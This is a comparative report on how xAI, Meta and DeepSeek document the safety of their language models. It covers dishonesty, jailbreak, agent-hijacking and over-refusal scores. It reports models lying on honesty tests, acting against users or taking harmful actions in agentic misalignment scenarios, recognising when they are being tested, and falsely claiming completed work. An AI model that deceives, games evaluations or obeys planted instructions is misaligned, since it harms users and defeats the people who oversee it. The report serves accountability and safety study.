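Without reasoning, Grok 4 Fast had a dishonesty rate of 63%, which was over the limit. With reasoning on, the rate was 47%, just under it. xAI could not make the same excuse for the higher rate as before, because Grok 4 Fast was a general model.

Whether this counts as a second breach depends on what xAI meant by a "system". If it meant the whole product, it could have cited the result for the more honest mode. But xAI sold the mode without reasoning for applications that need the fastest answers, and customers who chose it always got the model that scored 63%. A limit wouldn't protect those customers if a developer could meet it by testing only the more honest mode.

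xAI also found a cheap way to improve the scores. Adding a short instruction to answer truthfully and not mislead the user cut the dishonesty rate to 21% with reasoning and 54% without. Even then, the mode without reasoning was over the limit. xAI left the instruction out of the prompt it deployed and recommended that developers add it themselves if their application is sensitive to truthfulness.

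The card contradicts itself on this point. In the description of the test, xAI writes that it uses an honesty instruction in Grok 4 Fast, but in the results it writes that the deployed prompt has no such instruction. The first passage is probably left over from the Grok 4 card, which it closely follows and where the statement was true. If so, 47% and 63% were the scores that applied to customers who added no instructions of their own.

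Grok 4.1's dishonesty rate with reasoning was 49%, within a point of the 50% limit. The margin of error on 1,000 questions is about three points either way, so the true rate could have been above the limit. xAI writes that training the model to be honest lowered the rate at which it lies. It presumably means compared with the same model before that training, because both modes of Grok 4.1 were more dishonest than Grok 4. xAI also reports that its training reduced sycophancy, presumably by the same comparison, because the rate was 19% with reasoning and 23% without, compared with 7% for Grok 4.

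xAI kept the limit for a while. In the December 2025 update, by then called the *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework*, xAI (2025) repeated it word for word, three months after the reports about Grok Code Fast 1. It disappeared in the version that took effect on 30 June 2026. There xAI (2026) promises to release a model only if its risks are "acceptable", and describes risk tiers and safety margins without giving a number for any of them.

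Two weeks later, in the Grok 4.5 card, SpaceXAI described its MASK result as "a release indicator rather than a pass/fail result". The new score was under 1%, which would easily have met the old limit, though it came from a different version of the test.

### Why the scores don't line up across cards

xAI has used at least three versions of MASK. In the Grok 4.20 card, xAI reports 27% on "a modified version", doesn't explain the modification, and sets the result beside Grok 4's 43%. That is the same figure as in Grok 4's own card, which came from the original test. xAI concludes that Grok 4.20 is "significantly more honest". It may well be, but some of the improvement could come from the changed test, and there is no way to tell how much.

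The third version is MASK-Rectified, which SpaceXAI introduced with Grok 4.5. It no longer counts an answer as a lie when the model is obviously playing a role and shows that it knows this. The change is sensible, since an actor reading lines isn't lying, and it answers part of the criticism of the original test. But it also makes the fall from 27% to 0.67% weak evidence of how much more honest Grok became. SpaceXAI could have settled this by running the new version on Grok 4.20 or the old one on Grok 4.5, but the cards include neither result.

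xAI disclosed in November 2025 that its earlier refusal results covered only English requests, and it warns readers not to compare them directly with Grok 4.1's. Grok 4, Grok Code Fast 1 and Grok 4 Fast all answered 0% of plain harmful requests, whereas Grok 4.1, tested in six languages, answered 7% with reasoning and 5% without. Grok 4.1 may have been more likely to help with crimes, or the older models might also have failed in Russian or Arabic. Surprisingly, Grok 4.1 answered fewer of these requests when a jailbreak was added, at most 2%, perhaps because the jailbreaks were so conspicuous that they triggered refusals.

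Even a single model's score can change after publication. Grok 4 scored 60% on the virology test in its own card and in the Grok 4.1 card, but 55% in the Grok 4.20 card. In September 2025, before the 55% figure appeared, xAI wrote that Grok 4 Fast's dangerous capabilities "approach" those of Grok 4 but remain below them. Grok 4 Fast had scored 54.5% on virology, which is clearly below 60% but practically level with 55%. On multiple-choice questions about hacking, it was already slightly ahead of Grok 4, with 81.4% against 79%.

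The most reliable comparison is between Grok 4.5 and Grok 4.6, because SpaceXAI reports both in one card at the same reasoning setting. The two models are also closely related, as SpaceXAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for Grok 4.5* (2026) describes Grok 4.6 as a version of Grok 4.5 that was fine-tuned, or trained further.

That extra training improved some safety scores and worsened others. According to SpaceXAI, compliance with a standard set of jailbreaks fell from 0.73% to 0.04%, and refusals of dangerous biology requests rose from 97.9% to 100%. But on StrongREJECT, another set of jailbreaks, compliance rose from 1.5% to 3.9%. Rates also rose for dishonesty on MASK-Rectified (0.67% to 1.90%), failures in conversations about self-harm (0.50% to 0.84%) and made-up claims (0.98% to 1.7%).

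All of these rates are low, and some of the changes may be noise. If MASK-Rectified still has about 1,000 questions, the number of lies rose from about 7 to 19. Still, Grok 4.6 scored differently from Grok 4.5 on several tests, and the newer model did not always do better.

### What the cards leave out

Grok 4.20 in multi-agent mode has no score on MASK, AgentDojo or AgentHarm. xAI explains that MASK needs to replace the system prompt, which would interfere with the instructions each agent receives. That is a fair technical reason, but xAI gives no reason for omitting AgentDojo and AgentHarm, which test agents and are therefore the most relevant of the three to a product made of several agents.

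Where both modes have scores, the results are close, with the multi-agent mode usually a little worse. With a jailbreak in the user's message, the multi-agent mode answered 2% of harmful requests and the single agent 1%. The multi-agent mode was also more overconfident on very hard questions, with a typical gap of 26 points between its stated confidence and its actual accuracy, compared with 19 for the single agent. It did slightly better on one of two sycophancy tests. These scores don't help much in predicting how a team of agents would handle planted instructions, because the agents might catch each other's mistakes, or one hijacked agent might mislead the rest.

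A third of AgentDojo's attacks succeeded against the single-agent version of Grok 4.20, compared with 2% for Grok 4 and at most 5% for Grok 4.1. This is the worst hijacking score in any Grok card. Readers could easily miss this increase, and the rise on AgentHarm from 14% to 30%, because the table for those two tests gives only Grok 4.20's figures, although xAI includes Grok 4's scores for honesty, sycophancy, biology and hacking. The text beneath the table discusses how much safety training improved resistance to attack.

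xAI ran some tests on slightly early checkpoints. This probably didn't matter much for biology, because late changes to a model are usually small, but it could matter more for a score near a limit, such as Grok 4 Fast's 47% with reasoning. xAI doesn't explain why it dropped three tests for Grok Code Fast 1, though political bias and persuasion at least seem less important for a programming tool.

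### Tests that disappeared in 2026

The Grok 4.20 card of April 2026 still opens with the aim of assessing the model's safety. In the Grok 4.5 and Grok 4.6 cards, SpaceXAI instead writes that the "primary purpose" is to detail the model's capabilities. In the Grok 4.6 card, the results on coding, office work, engineering, AI research and search take up 21 pages, and the safety results take up 11. On its *Trust & Safety* page, xAI still promises detailed cards for each frontier model that cover safety evaluations as well as capabilities, and the Grok 4.5 and Grok 4.6 cards cover both.

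The Grok 4.5 and Grok 4.6 cards cover some safety topics better than the older ones did. Both report results on self-harm, and the Grok 4.6 card adds tests of attacks that unfold over a long conversation. But both cards omit AgentDojo and AgentHarm, on which Grok 4.20 had just scored poorly. The jailbreak tests measure whether a user can talk the model into something harmful, so they don't replace AgentDojo, which tests whether text from a third party can turn the model against its user. Neither card shows how often such an attack works, though each model was the default in xAI's coding agent at launch.

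In the Grok 4.6 card, SpaceXAI writes that the model scores below its framework's safety thresholds for dangerous biology and chemistry knowledge. The company's published framework lists no such thresholds, so readers can't check the claim.

The Grok 4.20 card also included an automated alignment audit, which the next two cards do not. xAI built the audit tool on Petri 2.0, an auditing program from researchers at Anthropic. People write the starting scenarios, and the tool turns each one into a detailed situation that pushes Grok towards a particular kind of bad behaviour. xAI then reports how often Grok behaves that way. A tool like this can find problems that a fixed list of questions would miss.

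The audit was also the only test in that card to compare three generations of Grok, and Grok 4.20 did better than its predecessors on much of it. It acted against the user's interests in 14% of the relevant scenarios, down from 23% for Grok 4 and 22% for Grok 4.1. In some of these cases it had evidence that the people it worked for were doing something terrible, such as deliberately flooding a village. It also validated users' delusions less often than the earlier models. But when the system prompt encouraged misuse, Grok 4.20 went along 32% of the time, twice as often as Grok 4. xAI attributes this to the model's improved ability to follow instructions, which it also suggests as a reason for the better MASK score.

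In ordinary chat, Grok 4.1 cooperated with misuse in 33% of the audit's scenarios, compared with 19% for Grok 4 and 14% for Grok 4.20. Five months earlier, xAI had reported in Grok 4.1's card that the model refused almost all harmful requests. Both findings can be true because the audit's scenarios were more elaborate than those requests, but Grok 4.1's users learned about the audit's finding only once the model's replacement had arrived.

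The behaviour section of the Grok 4.5 card has three short tests, which are MASK-Rectified, sycophancy and Epistemic Bias, a new measure of political slant on which the model scored 20.4%. The Grok 4.6 card includes only the first two. SpaceXAI also dropped FalseClaimBench, which tests whether a coding agent claims to have done work it didn't do. Grok 4.5 had scored 84% on it, where higher is better, ahead of every rival listed. FalseClaimBench would have been a far more useful honesty test than MASK for Grok Code Fast 1.

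xAI may still run audits in private. In the June 2026 framework, xAI describes simulated deployments in controlled sandboxes as part of its work on loss of control, but the two cards published since then contain no results from them. Without a card for Grok 4.7, it is unclear whether the audit or the hijacking test has returned.

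## How does Meta document the sizes of Llama and its later models?

Meta has documented its two model families differently. For Llama, the family of open-weight models it released up to 2025, it usually wrote one model card for several sizes, with detailed scores for ability and very few for safety. In April 2026 it started a new family, Muse, which it mostly runs on its own servers. It published long safety reports with dozens of scores for the first Muse models. It is less clear what documentation it has published for the models released since August 2026.

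### One card for three sizes

Meta released Llama 3.1 on 23 July 2024 in three sizes, with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters (8B, 70B and 405B). Their shared model card lists capability benchmark scores for each size but describes the safety tests in words. The safety numbers are in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), a paper Meta published alongside the models, and most of them are for the 405B model.

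Meta mainly measured the violation rate, which is how often a model gives an answer that breaks Meta's content rules, and the false refusal rate, which is how often it turns down a harmless request. The paper also compares sizes on some hacking tests. When prompts tried to get the model to misuse a code interpreter, the 405B model complied 10.4% of the time and the 70B model 3.8%. But in simulated phishing, an AI judge rated 24% of the 70B model's attempts successful, against 14% for the 405B model. Meta ran the phishing test and an autonomous hacking test only on the two larger models.

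The paper also reports that the 8B model needed a larger share of safety examples in its training data than the 70B model to become about as safe. Larger models were better at telling a harmful request from one that only sounded harmful. So a developer that trains a small model on the same mixture as a large one should expect the small model to be less safe, and a violation rate for the 405B model is weak evidence about the 8B model, which far more people can run.

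In September 2024 Meta released Llama 3.2, with two small text models for phones (1B and 3B) and two larger models that also read images (11B and 90B). Meta made the small models by cutting down Llama 3.1 8B and training the result partly on the outputs of the 8B and 70B models. In their model card, Meta makes an explicit carry-over argument, which is that a variant needs little or no testing of its own because a related model was tested. Meta had tested whether Llama 3.1 70B and 405B would help people plan a chemical or biological attack, and it decided that the results also applied to the 1B and 3B models, which were smaller and less capable.

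This is a good argument about dangerous knowledge, because a model with less than a hundredth of the 405B model's parameters is very unlikely to contain more information about nerve agents. The argument would be a bad one for refusals, and Meta didn't apply it to them. In the same card, Meta warns that systems built on smaller models will strike a different balance between safety and helpfulness, and tells developers to check that theirs are safe enough, but it gives them no violation rates to use as a baseline. A month later, Meta released quantised versions of both models and added their ability scores to the card, again without safety scores.

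Based on targeted tests, Meta reported that an increase in scientific ability was unlikely for the image models, but it gave no figures. The card for Llama 3.3, a single 70B text model from December 2024, describes Meta's tests of the Llama 3 family rather than giving separate results for the new model.

### Llama 4 and the wrong Maverick

Meta released Llama 4 on 5 April 2025 in two versions. Scout has 109 billion parameters and Maverick has 400 billion, though each uses only 17 billion at a time. In their shared model card, Meta describes tests on chemical and biological weapons, child safety and hacking, and concludes that the models don't plausibly enable catastrophic cyberattacks. The card has no scores for these tests and doesn't separate the findings for Scout from those for Maverick. Meta did not publish a technical paper for Llama 4 like the one for Llama 3.

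In the launch post, Meta wrote that Llama 4 refused fewer than 2% of questions on debated political and social topics, compared with 7% for Llama 3.3, but it didn't specify which Llama 4 model it had tested.

Meta also announced a third model, Behemoth, which had nearly two trillion parameters and was still in training. The post gives Behemoth's scores on science and maths benchmarks, including 95.0% on MATH-500, but no safety results. Meta never released Behemoth, so the omission did not put users at direct risk, although Meta had used it to train Maverick.

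Meta later published some biology scores for Maverick as a point of comparison for a newer model. A chart in its *Muse Spark Contemplating Safety & Preparedness Report* (2026) shows Maverick scoring 26.1% on the Virology Capabilities Test, slightly above the human experts' score. The report is dated almost 14 months after Meta released Maverick's weights.

The best-known problem with Llama 4's documentation concerned Maverick's score on LMArena, a public leaderboard on which people compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. At launch, Meta advertised a score of 1417 for Maverick, which put it second, but the model that earned this score was not the one people could download. Meta called it an "experimental chat version" in its post and described it as "optimized for conversationality" in a note under a chart. Users soon noticed that it gave long, chatty answers full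 of emojis, while the released Maverick did not.

On 7 April LMArena responded that Meta's interpretation of LMArena's policy "did not match what we expect from model providers" and that Meta should have made the customisation clearer. LMArena published more than 2,000 of the head-to-head comparisons, changed its rules and added the released model to the leaderboard, where it ranked 32nd by 11 April. Meta replied that it experimented with "all types of custom variants" and that the chat version was one of them. Ahmad Al-Dahle, a Meta vice-president, denied a rumour that the company had trained Llama 4 on benchmark questions.

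Meta had disclosed the difference, though only in the small print, so it's an exaggeration to call this a secret swap. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh et al., 2025) counted 27 private variants that Meta had tested on LMArena before the launch. In January 2026 Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, told the Financial Times that the team had used different models for different benchmarks.

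The same thing could happen with a safety score, and it would be much harder to catch. Thousands of people could chat with both versions of Maverick and see that they differed. But the Llama 4 card doesn't identify the checkpoint behind its conclusions about weapons and hacking, and since it gives no scores, nobody outside Meta can rerun the tests and notice a mismatch.

### Who is responsible for an open model?

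Meta responds to many of these complaints by saying that a Llama model is only one part of a product. It writes in its model cards that the models are "not designed to be deployed in isolation", and it releases separate filters for developers to use with them. The main one, Llama Guard, is a language model trained to classify a user's message or the model's reply as safe or unsafe. Prompt Guard checks for jailbreaks and planted instructions, and Code Shield checks for insecure code. Developers decide which of these to use and are responsible for the result.

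There is a decent case for leaving the filters to developers. A developer knows whether its users are children, nurses or security researchers, which Meta doesn't, and can update a filter without retraining the model. In the Llama 3 paper, running Llama Guard on both inputs and outputs cut violations in English by 86% but roughly doubled false refusals, which only some products could tolerate. Meta couldn't force the filters on anyone anyway, because a person who has downloaded the weights can run the model without them.

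A developer who puts the 1B model in a phone app without a filter relies entirely on what the model learned in training, and Meta has published no violation rate for it. The standard Llama Guard 3 has 8 billion parameters, eight times as many as the model it would protect. Meta made a 1B version of Llama Guard for this purpose, but even that doubles the work for a small device. Developers with the least room for a filter therefore have the least information about whether they need one. Publishing scores with and without filters for every size would provide most of the missing information, and would cost Meta little compared with training the models.

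### The first Muse reports

Meta launched Muse Spark, the first model from Meta Superintelligence Labs, on 8 April 2026, according to its *Introducing Muse Spark*. The model powers the Meta AI assistant. Meta did not release the weights, and *Life After Llama*, an article on the launch, treats that decision as a turn away from the Llama strategy.

Meta published some safety results on the day it released the model. Fortune (2026) reported from Meta's technical post that the model had refused 98% of requests on one bioweapons benchmark. Meta's full account, the *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report*, is dated 28 April, 20 days later. The 150 or so pages beyond the headline figures include some much less flattering results.

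In the report, Meta applies its Advanced AI Scaling Framework, which succeeded its 2025 Frontier AI Framework. The earlier version covered chemical and biological weapons and hacking, and the new one adds loss of control. A model counts as "high risk" if it could substantially contribute to any of the listed catastrophic scenarios, and Meta may release it only if safeguards reduce the remaining risk to "moderate or lower". Meta couldn't rule out that, without safeguards, Muse Spark was high risk for chemical and biological weapons. It concluded that refusals, monitoring and action against persistent misuse were sufficient safeguards.

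Meta tested several configurations of Muse Spark: the bare model, a "helpful-only" version without safety training (to see what it could do if it never refused), and Meta AI's Instant and Thinking modes with the product's own prompt and filters. The bare model refused 11.0% of harmless questions about hacking, Thinking refused 17.6% and Instant refused 30.3%. On a test of sycophancy, where lower is better, the bare model scored 62.9% and Thinking scored 50.1%. A single score for Muse Spark would therefore have been wrong for most users. Meta also says it updates the product often, so the Meta AI results only describe it around launch.

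Most of the bad results involved agents. In AgentDojo, planted instructions hijacked Muse Spark in 11.7% of attempts, compared with 2.0% for GPT-5.4 and 0.2% for Claude Opus 4.6. In the Agentic Misalignment scenarios, Muse Spark took harmful actions 47.7% of the time, compared with 0% for the other two models. Meta explained that Meta AI didn't yet let users connect the outside tools that most of these attacks need. This is a stronger excuse than xAI gave for Grok Code Fast 1, because Meta ran the only copies of Muse Spark and could decide which tools to connect.

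Meta tested Meta AI against its ordinary content rules in many languages but gives no numbers, saying only that the product met internal standards. Apollo Research found that Muse Spark recognised that it was being tested more often than any other model Apollo had examined. In Meta's follow-up, this changed the model's behaviour in 3 of 20 evaluations, none of them about dangerous capabilities. This is a reason to treat the model's good scores on honesty and scheming with some caution.

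Meta promised further reports if it released versions with "distinct risk profiles". It kept the promise at least twice.

The first was for Contemplating, a mode in which several agents work on a hard problem together. *Life After Llama* notes that Meta claimed 58% for this mode on the benchmark Humanity's Last Exam, while an outside firm measured 39.9% for Thinking. The safety report followed on 3 June. It is much shorter than the first and has no hijacking tests, but Meta ran MASK on its multi-agent mode, which xAI had not done for Grok 4.20. The honesty score was 82.5%, down from 89.1% for ordinary Muse Spark. Refusals on the bioweapons benchmark fell from 98.0% to 95.4%, while the score for finding faults in laboratory protocols rose from 87.3% to 93.7%.

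These changes are modest, but most are for the worse, which is a reason to test such modes rather than assume that they match the standard model. Meta did assume this for hacking by agents, arguing that users of the chat window can't connect hacking tools and that the mode adds no meaningful ability "for a given token budget". The first argument is sound, but the second is beside the point because Contemplating is meant to use far more tokens than usual.

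### What changed in Muse Spark 1.1

Meta's *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (2026) is dated 9 July, the day the model launched. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark 1.1* describes the model as built for agents, and outside developers could now use it with their own tools through an API. Meta says plainly that the earlier explanation for the poor agent scores no longer applied. It based its assessment on the API because users can do the most with the model there.

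| Test | Muse Spark 1.0 | Muse Spark 1.1 | Better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agentic Misalignment | 47.7% | 1.1% | Lower |
| AgentDojo attack success | 11.9% | 0.7% | Lower |
| StrongREJECT jailbreak success | 25.2% | 0.5% | Lower |
| MASK honesty | 89.1% | 95.7% | Higher |
| Cybench hacking challenges solved | 65.4% | 92.9% | Lower, for misuse risk |

Almost all the abilities that matter for an agent changed in the three months between the model's two versions, so readers could not have predicted the 1.1 scores from the April report. Because the Cybench score rose, Meta could no longer rule out a "high risk" rating for hacking, and it added safeguards for that too.

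Meta reported a StrongREJECT score of 44.6% for Muse Spark 1.0 in April, but 25.2% in the later report. The score for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro also fell between the two reports, from 81.7% to 51.0%, so Meta probably changed the test or how it summarised the attacks. Gemini's scores on Agentic Misalignment and AgentDojo barely changed, which makes comparisons between the older and newer models on those tests more trustworthy. The newer model may also have got better at spotting tests, since its score on a measure of situational awareness rose from 29.3% to 55.1%.

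As with Llama, Meta leaves some safeguards to customers who use the API. It recommends that they add their own and restrict which tools the model can use. Meta ran its hijacking tests on the model without outside defences and, unlike with Llama, gave customers the resulting figures.

### After August 2026

After 1.1, Meta released new models nearly every month, and their safety results are harder to pin down.

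| Model | Launch | Safety results |
|---|---|---|
| Muse Spark 1.2 | 5 August 2026 | None known |
| Muse Glimmer (open weights) | August 2026 | Unsettled; Meta has published a card |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 2 September 2026 | Unsettled |
| Muse Wonder and Wonder Full | 12 October 2026 | Unsettled; one card for both |
| Muse Spark Open (open weights) | 15 October 2026 | In the card, according to Meta |
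| Muse Ember | 9 November 2026 | Unsettled; Meta has published an evaluation report |
| Muse Ember 1.1 | 8 December 2026 | Unsettled; the launch post has a safety section |

"Unsettled" here means that Meta has published a document about testing the model, but it isn't established that the document contains safety scores. This is partly because Meta's names for these documents vary. It called the first two "safety and preparedness" reports and the third an "evaluation report", and the launch post for Muse Spark 1.3 links to an "evaluation methodology". A methodology report probably doesn't contain safety scores, since the one for Muse Spark Open covers the benchmarks and Meta sends readers to the model card for safety.

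Muse Spark 1.2 is the clearest gap in Meta's safety reporting. No safety report for it is known, though Meta may have published one that is hard to find. Campbell's *Meta introduces Muse Code, its take on a coding agent* (2026) reported that the model arrived with Muse Code, Meta's coding agent. No safety results are known for Muse Image or Muse Voice Transcribe either, both of which Meta's developer page *Muse Spark 1.3* lists beside the text models.

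Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark 1.3* (2026) says that the existing reasoning settings were available at once, but that the highest, "max", would have to wait for "additional safety testing". Such a delay is unusual, and Meta evidently thinks that more reasoning can change the risk enough to justify it. xAI has published no safety results for its own top setting. AlternativeTo's *Meta introduces Muse Spark 1.3 for agentic and coding work* (2026) also mentions stronger resistance to planted instructions, but gives no score.

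Meta's *Muse Wonder* (2026) introduces two models, Wonder and Wonder Full, which only Muse Code subscribers can use. Both build on larger base models than Muse Spark, so the Spark reports can't replace testing either model. Pogorelec's *Meta outlines Muse Wonder safeguards for AI agents acting on your behalf* (2026) covers the security side of the launch.

Meta's *Introducing Our Smallest, Most Efficient Model* (2026) presents Muse Ember, a low-priced model for tool calls, long documents and other jobs that agents repeat all day. Many buyers would find its AgentDojo score more useful than the post's price comparisons. Only a month later, Meta's *Muse Ember 1.1* (2026) introduced a new version that replaced it as the best small Muse model.

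### Open weights again

Meta returned to releasing open weights with Muse Glimmer, a model of about 30 billion parameters. NVIDIA's *Muse Glimmer*, a catalogue page, describes it as distilled from Muse Spark for agents on home computers. A second NVIDIA page says Meta also released two versions quantised to about 4 bits. When that page describes safety evaluations on content, agents, privacy and catastrophic risk, it refers to Glimmer as one model and gives no results. Copies are already circulating. Arpecious's *Optime 30B*, on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, uses Meta's Glimmer card under a different model name. If Arpecious changed the weights, the card does not describe the model it accompanies.

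Muse Spark Open is far larger, at 816 billion parameters. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) states that the model had extra safety training because its weights are public, and that it met the release thresholds of the framework, which Meta now calls the Meta Superintelligence Scaling Framework. According to the post, the card contains detailed results, and a full evaluation report will be "available soon". Meta declined to sign the EU's code of practice for such models in 2025.

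The open-weights Muse Spark is probably a version of 1.2, since the file name of the launch post's illustration contains "muse-spark-1-2-open-weights". Version 1.2 has no known safety report, and the reports on the earlier models wouldn't be enough. In April, Meta didn't test attacks in which someone retrains the model to remove its safety training, because users didn't have access to the weights, as they do now. The launch post doesn't mention such a test, though the model card may.

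Meta also advertises Muse Spark Open for home use on two Mac Studios, which together have about 1,000 gigabytes of memory. At 16 bits per weight the model would need about 1,630 gigabytes, so the home version must store its weights at lower precision. Meta doesn't specify in the post which precision it used for the safety tests. Others are making even smaller copies, such as Unsloth's *Muse-Spark-Open-816B-A42B-GGUF*, which includes a 4-bit version. In April, Meta relied on filtering and monitoring to bring Muse Spark's risk down from "high", but a model running on a home computer has no Meta AI filter and nobody monitoring it for misuse.

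## What does DeepSeek publish about the safety of its releases?

DeepSeek, an AI company in Hangzhou, China, lets anyone download the weights of its main models, as Meta did with Llama. It has published detailed safety results for its best-known model, the reasoning model R1 from January 2025, and for V3, the general model it had launched 25 days earlier. It released these results in September 2025, after it had replaced both models on its own service. No safety results from DeepSeek are known for any later model, although outside testers, including the US government, have examined several of them.

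| Model | Release | DeepSeek's documents | Safety results |
|---|---|---|---|
| V3 | 26 December 2024 | Paper | September 2025, with R1's |
| R1 | 20 January 2025 | Paper, later revised for Nature | September 2025 |
| R1-Zero and six distilled models | January 2025 | Same paper as R1 | None known |
| V3-0324 | 24 March 2025 | Release note | None known |
| R1-0528 | 28 May 2025 | Release note | None known |
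| V3.1 | 21 August 2025 | Release note | None known |
| V3.1-Terminus | 22 September 2025 | Release note | None known |
| V3.2-Exp | 29 September 2025 | Release note; part of the V3.2 paper | None known |
| V3.2 and V3.2-Speciale | 1 December 2025 | Paper | None known |
| V4-Pro and V4-Flash (previews) | 24 April 2026 | Paper | None known |
| V4-Flash (final) | 31 July 2026 | Release note | None known, apart from a hacking score |
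| V4-Pro (final) | 13 August 2026 | Release note | None known, apart from a hacking score |
| V4-Flash-Vision-Exp | 21 August 2026 | Release note | None known |
| V4.1-Flash | 10 September 2026 | Release note | None known, apart from hacking scores |
| V4.1-Flash-1017 | 17 October 2026 | Release note | None known |

The dates come from DeepSeek's *Change Log* (2026), which records changes to its API. Where the entry is "None known", a result may still appear in a card posted with the model's weights, which DeepSeek shares on public sites. For example, TechNode's *DeepSeek releases V3.1 Terminus model with improved stability* (2025) reports that V3.1-Terminus was available on Hugging Face and ModelScope, a similar Chinese site.

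DeepSeek's release notes mostly list benchmark scores and new features. In the notes for R1-0528, DeepSeek claims that the update "significantly suppressed" the model's tendency to make things up, but gives no figure.

DeepSeek also changed models without changing the names that customers used. Until July 2026, software could call DeepSeek's reasoning model by the name "deepseek-reasoner". Over 18 months, that name referred to seven models in turn: R1, R1-0528, V3.1, V3.1-Terminus, V3.2-Exp, V3.2 and V4-Flash. Of these, only R1 has known safety results.

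### The two versions of the R1 paper

*DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes how DeepSeek trained the model. The January version reports tests of maths, coding, general knowledge and writing, and has no section on safety.

Nature published a revised version of the R1 paper, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025), in September 2025 after peer review. The revision includes an ethics statement and describes a reward model trained on 106,000 prompts to tell safe answers from unsafe ones. Its supplement devotes about 11 pages to safety, including test results.

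Security Boulevard's *DeepSeek Reveals AI Safety Risks in Landmark Study* (2025) described the publication as a significant shift towards openness, since Chinese companies had disclosed less about safety than American ones. It also called R1 and V3 DeepSeek's "latest models", although V3.1 was already out.

For four of the six public benchmarks, DeepSeek also reused existing results that it had copied in April 2025 from the website of HELM, an independent testing platform at Stanford University.

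### How the risk-control system works

DeepSeek tested R1 both alone and with what it calls a risk control system, which it uses on its official services. After each exchange, the system checks the user's message against a list of sensitive keywords. If it finds a match, it sends the question and R1's answer to DeepSeek-V3, so a harmful question that contains none of the keywords is not sent to V3. The prompt to V3 sets out 11 safety standards. V3 lists any that the answer breaks, and the system uses this list to decide whether to withdraw the exchange.

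Most of the standards concern harms such as drug-making, fraud, self-harm and discrimination. But answers must also follow "relevant local policies" and must not teach people how to get round network restrictions. The system therefore seems to refuse some requests to enforce Chinese content rules rather than to prevent harm.

### What the tests found

DeepSeek wrote its own safety test of 1,120 questions, with 20 in Chinese and 20 in English on each of 28 topics. A version of GPT-4o classified each answer as safe, unsafe or a refusal, and on a sample its labels matched those of human judges more than 95% of the time. DeepSeek then combined the questions with 2,232 jailbreak templates, and separately translated the questions into 50 languages.

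| Test | R1 alone | R1 with risk control | V3 alone | GPT-4o (May 2024) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe answers to direct questions | 25.2% | 8.5% | 17.6% | 22.0% |
| Refusals of direct questions | 5.6% | 27.3% | 8.1% | 17.1% |
| Unsafe answers with a jailbreak | 85.9% | 4.3% | 36.4% | 30.4% |
| HarmBench safety score (higher is better) | 35.0% | 89.3% | 67.0% | 72.7% |
| Safety score across 50 languages (higher is better) | 74.2% | 85.9% | 75.3% | 75.2% |

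The jailbreak result is the most worrying. R1 and V3 started from the same base model and were only about eight points apart on direct questions, but with a jailbreak added, R1 gave unsafe answers more than twice as often. A developer that tested V3 and assumed the result held for R1 would have greatly underestimated how often R1 gives unsafe answers when jailbroken.

DeepSeek suggests that open models are more exposed to jailbreaks because people who run them locally have no risk-control system. Local copies do lack one, but this doesn't explain R1's score, since Alibaba's Qwen2.5, also open-weight, gave unsafe answers to 29.7% of the jailbreak prompts, about the same as GPT-4o. The difference between V3 and R1 more likely comes from how DeepSeek trained R1 to reason.

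With the risk-control system on, adding a jailbreak reduced R1's share of unsafe answers from 8.5% to 4.3%. xAI saw something similar with Grok 4.1. The jailbreak templates may contain so many suspicious words that they trigger the keyword list. With the system on, R1 also refused 87.3% of the jailbreak prompts, so its low share of unsafe answers came mainly from refusals.

In the ethics statement, Guo and colleagues conclude that R1's own safety is "generally at a moderate level", comparable to GPT-4o's. The test results support that comparison for direct questions and for the 50 languages, but not for jailbreaks. The word "moderate" is also doubtful, because the supplement groups R1 alone with GPT-4o as "relatively unsafe models". The scores for other companies' models include whatever filters those companies use, which puts R1 alone at a disadvantage in the comparison.

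DeepSeek also writes that R1 performs "exceptionally well" on questions about illegal and criminal behaviour. This is true only when R1 runs with the risk-control system, which cut the share of those questions that got unsafe answers from 28.9%, the highest of any model in the comparison, to 6.6%.

R1 alone failed 65% of HarmBench, a public set of harmful requests. HarmBench is the only one of the six public benchmarks with a separate score for R1 alone. On the other five, which cover topics such as self-harm, social bias and needless refusals, R1 scored between 94.8% and 97.5%. DeepSeek attributes the poor HarmBench result to copyright questions, since R1 will write out song lyrics on request. Copyright can explain only part of the result, because it accounts for about a quarter of HarmBench's standard text requests.

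Hiding R1's chain of thought raised its safety score on HarmBench from 35.0% to 58.0%, so on many questions only the reasoning contained harmful material. *The Hidden Risks of Large Reasoning Models* (2025), an independent study, also found that R1 models' thinking was a greater safety concern than their final answers.

The score across 50 languages also needs careful interpretation, because DeepSeek gave five points for a safe answer, four for a refusal and none for an unsafe answer. A model that refused everything would score 80%, which is more than R1 scored on its own. R1 scored at least 60% in every language, whereas V3 on its own fell below 60% in one, Somali, where it scored 50.4%.

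All of these tests assess the content of answers. DeepSeek reports nothing on how much R1 could help an expert with a biological weapon, how well it could hack, or whether it deceives its users. DeepSeek also reports no hijacking tests, which is reasonable because R1 couldn't use tools.

### Who gets the protection?

Like Meta's filters for Llama, the risk-control system is separate from the model's weights. It runs on DeepSeek's servers and protects people who use R1 in DeepSeek's app. The "R1 alone" column applies to the downloaded model, which doesn't include the filter. R1 had been downloaded 10.9 million times from Hugging Face by September 2025, according to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*. That count can include repeat downloads by the same person, but many copies without the filter clearly exist.

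DeepSeek recommends that developers who offer R1 to others build a similar filtering system, and it published the full review prompt for them to adapt. This helps companies that want a safe product, but people who want to misuse the model have no reason to install a filter. They can also retrain the model to weaken its safety training, as DeepSeek acknowledges in the ethics statement.

On 13 November 2026, DeepSeek announced that it was opening several features of its app to developers who use its models through the API, including a safety check that reviews both the user's message and the model's answer. This suggests that API customers had previously been working without the app's check. Developers have to turn the check on themselves, and the announcement offers it for the Flash model without mentioning V4-Pro. DeepSeek tells anyone who runs a public service to turn the check on. It has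 published no figures on how well the check works with its current models.

### The R1 models that DeepSeek didn't test for safety

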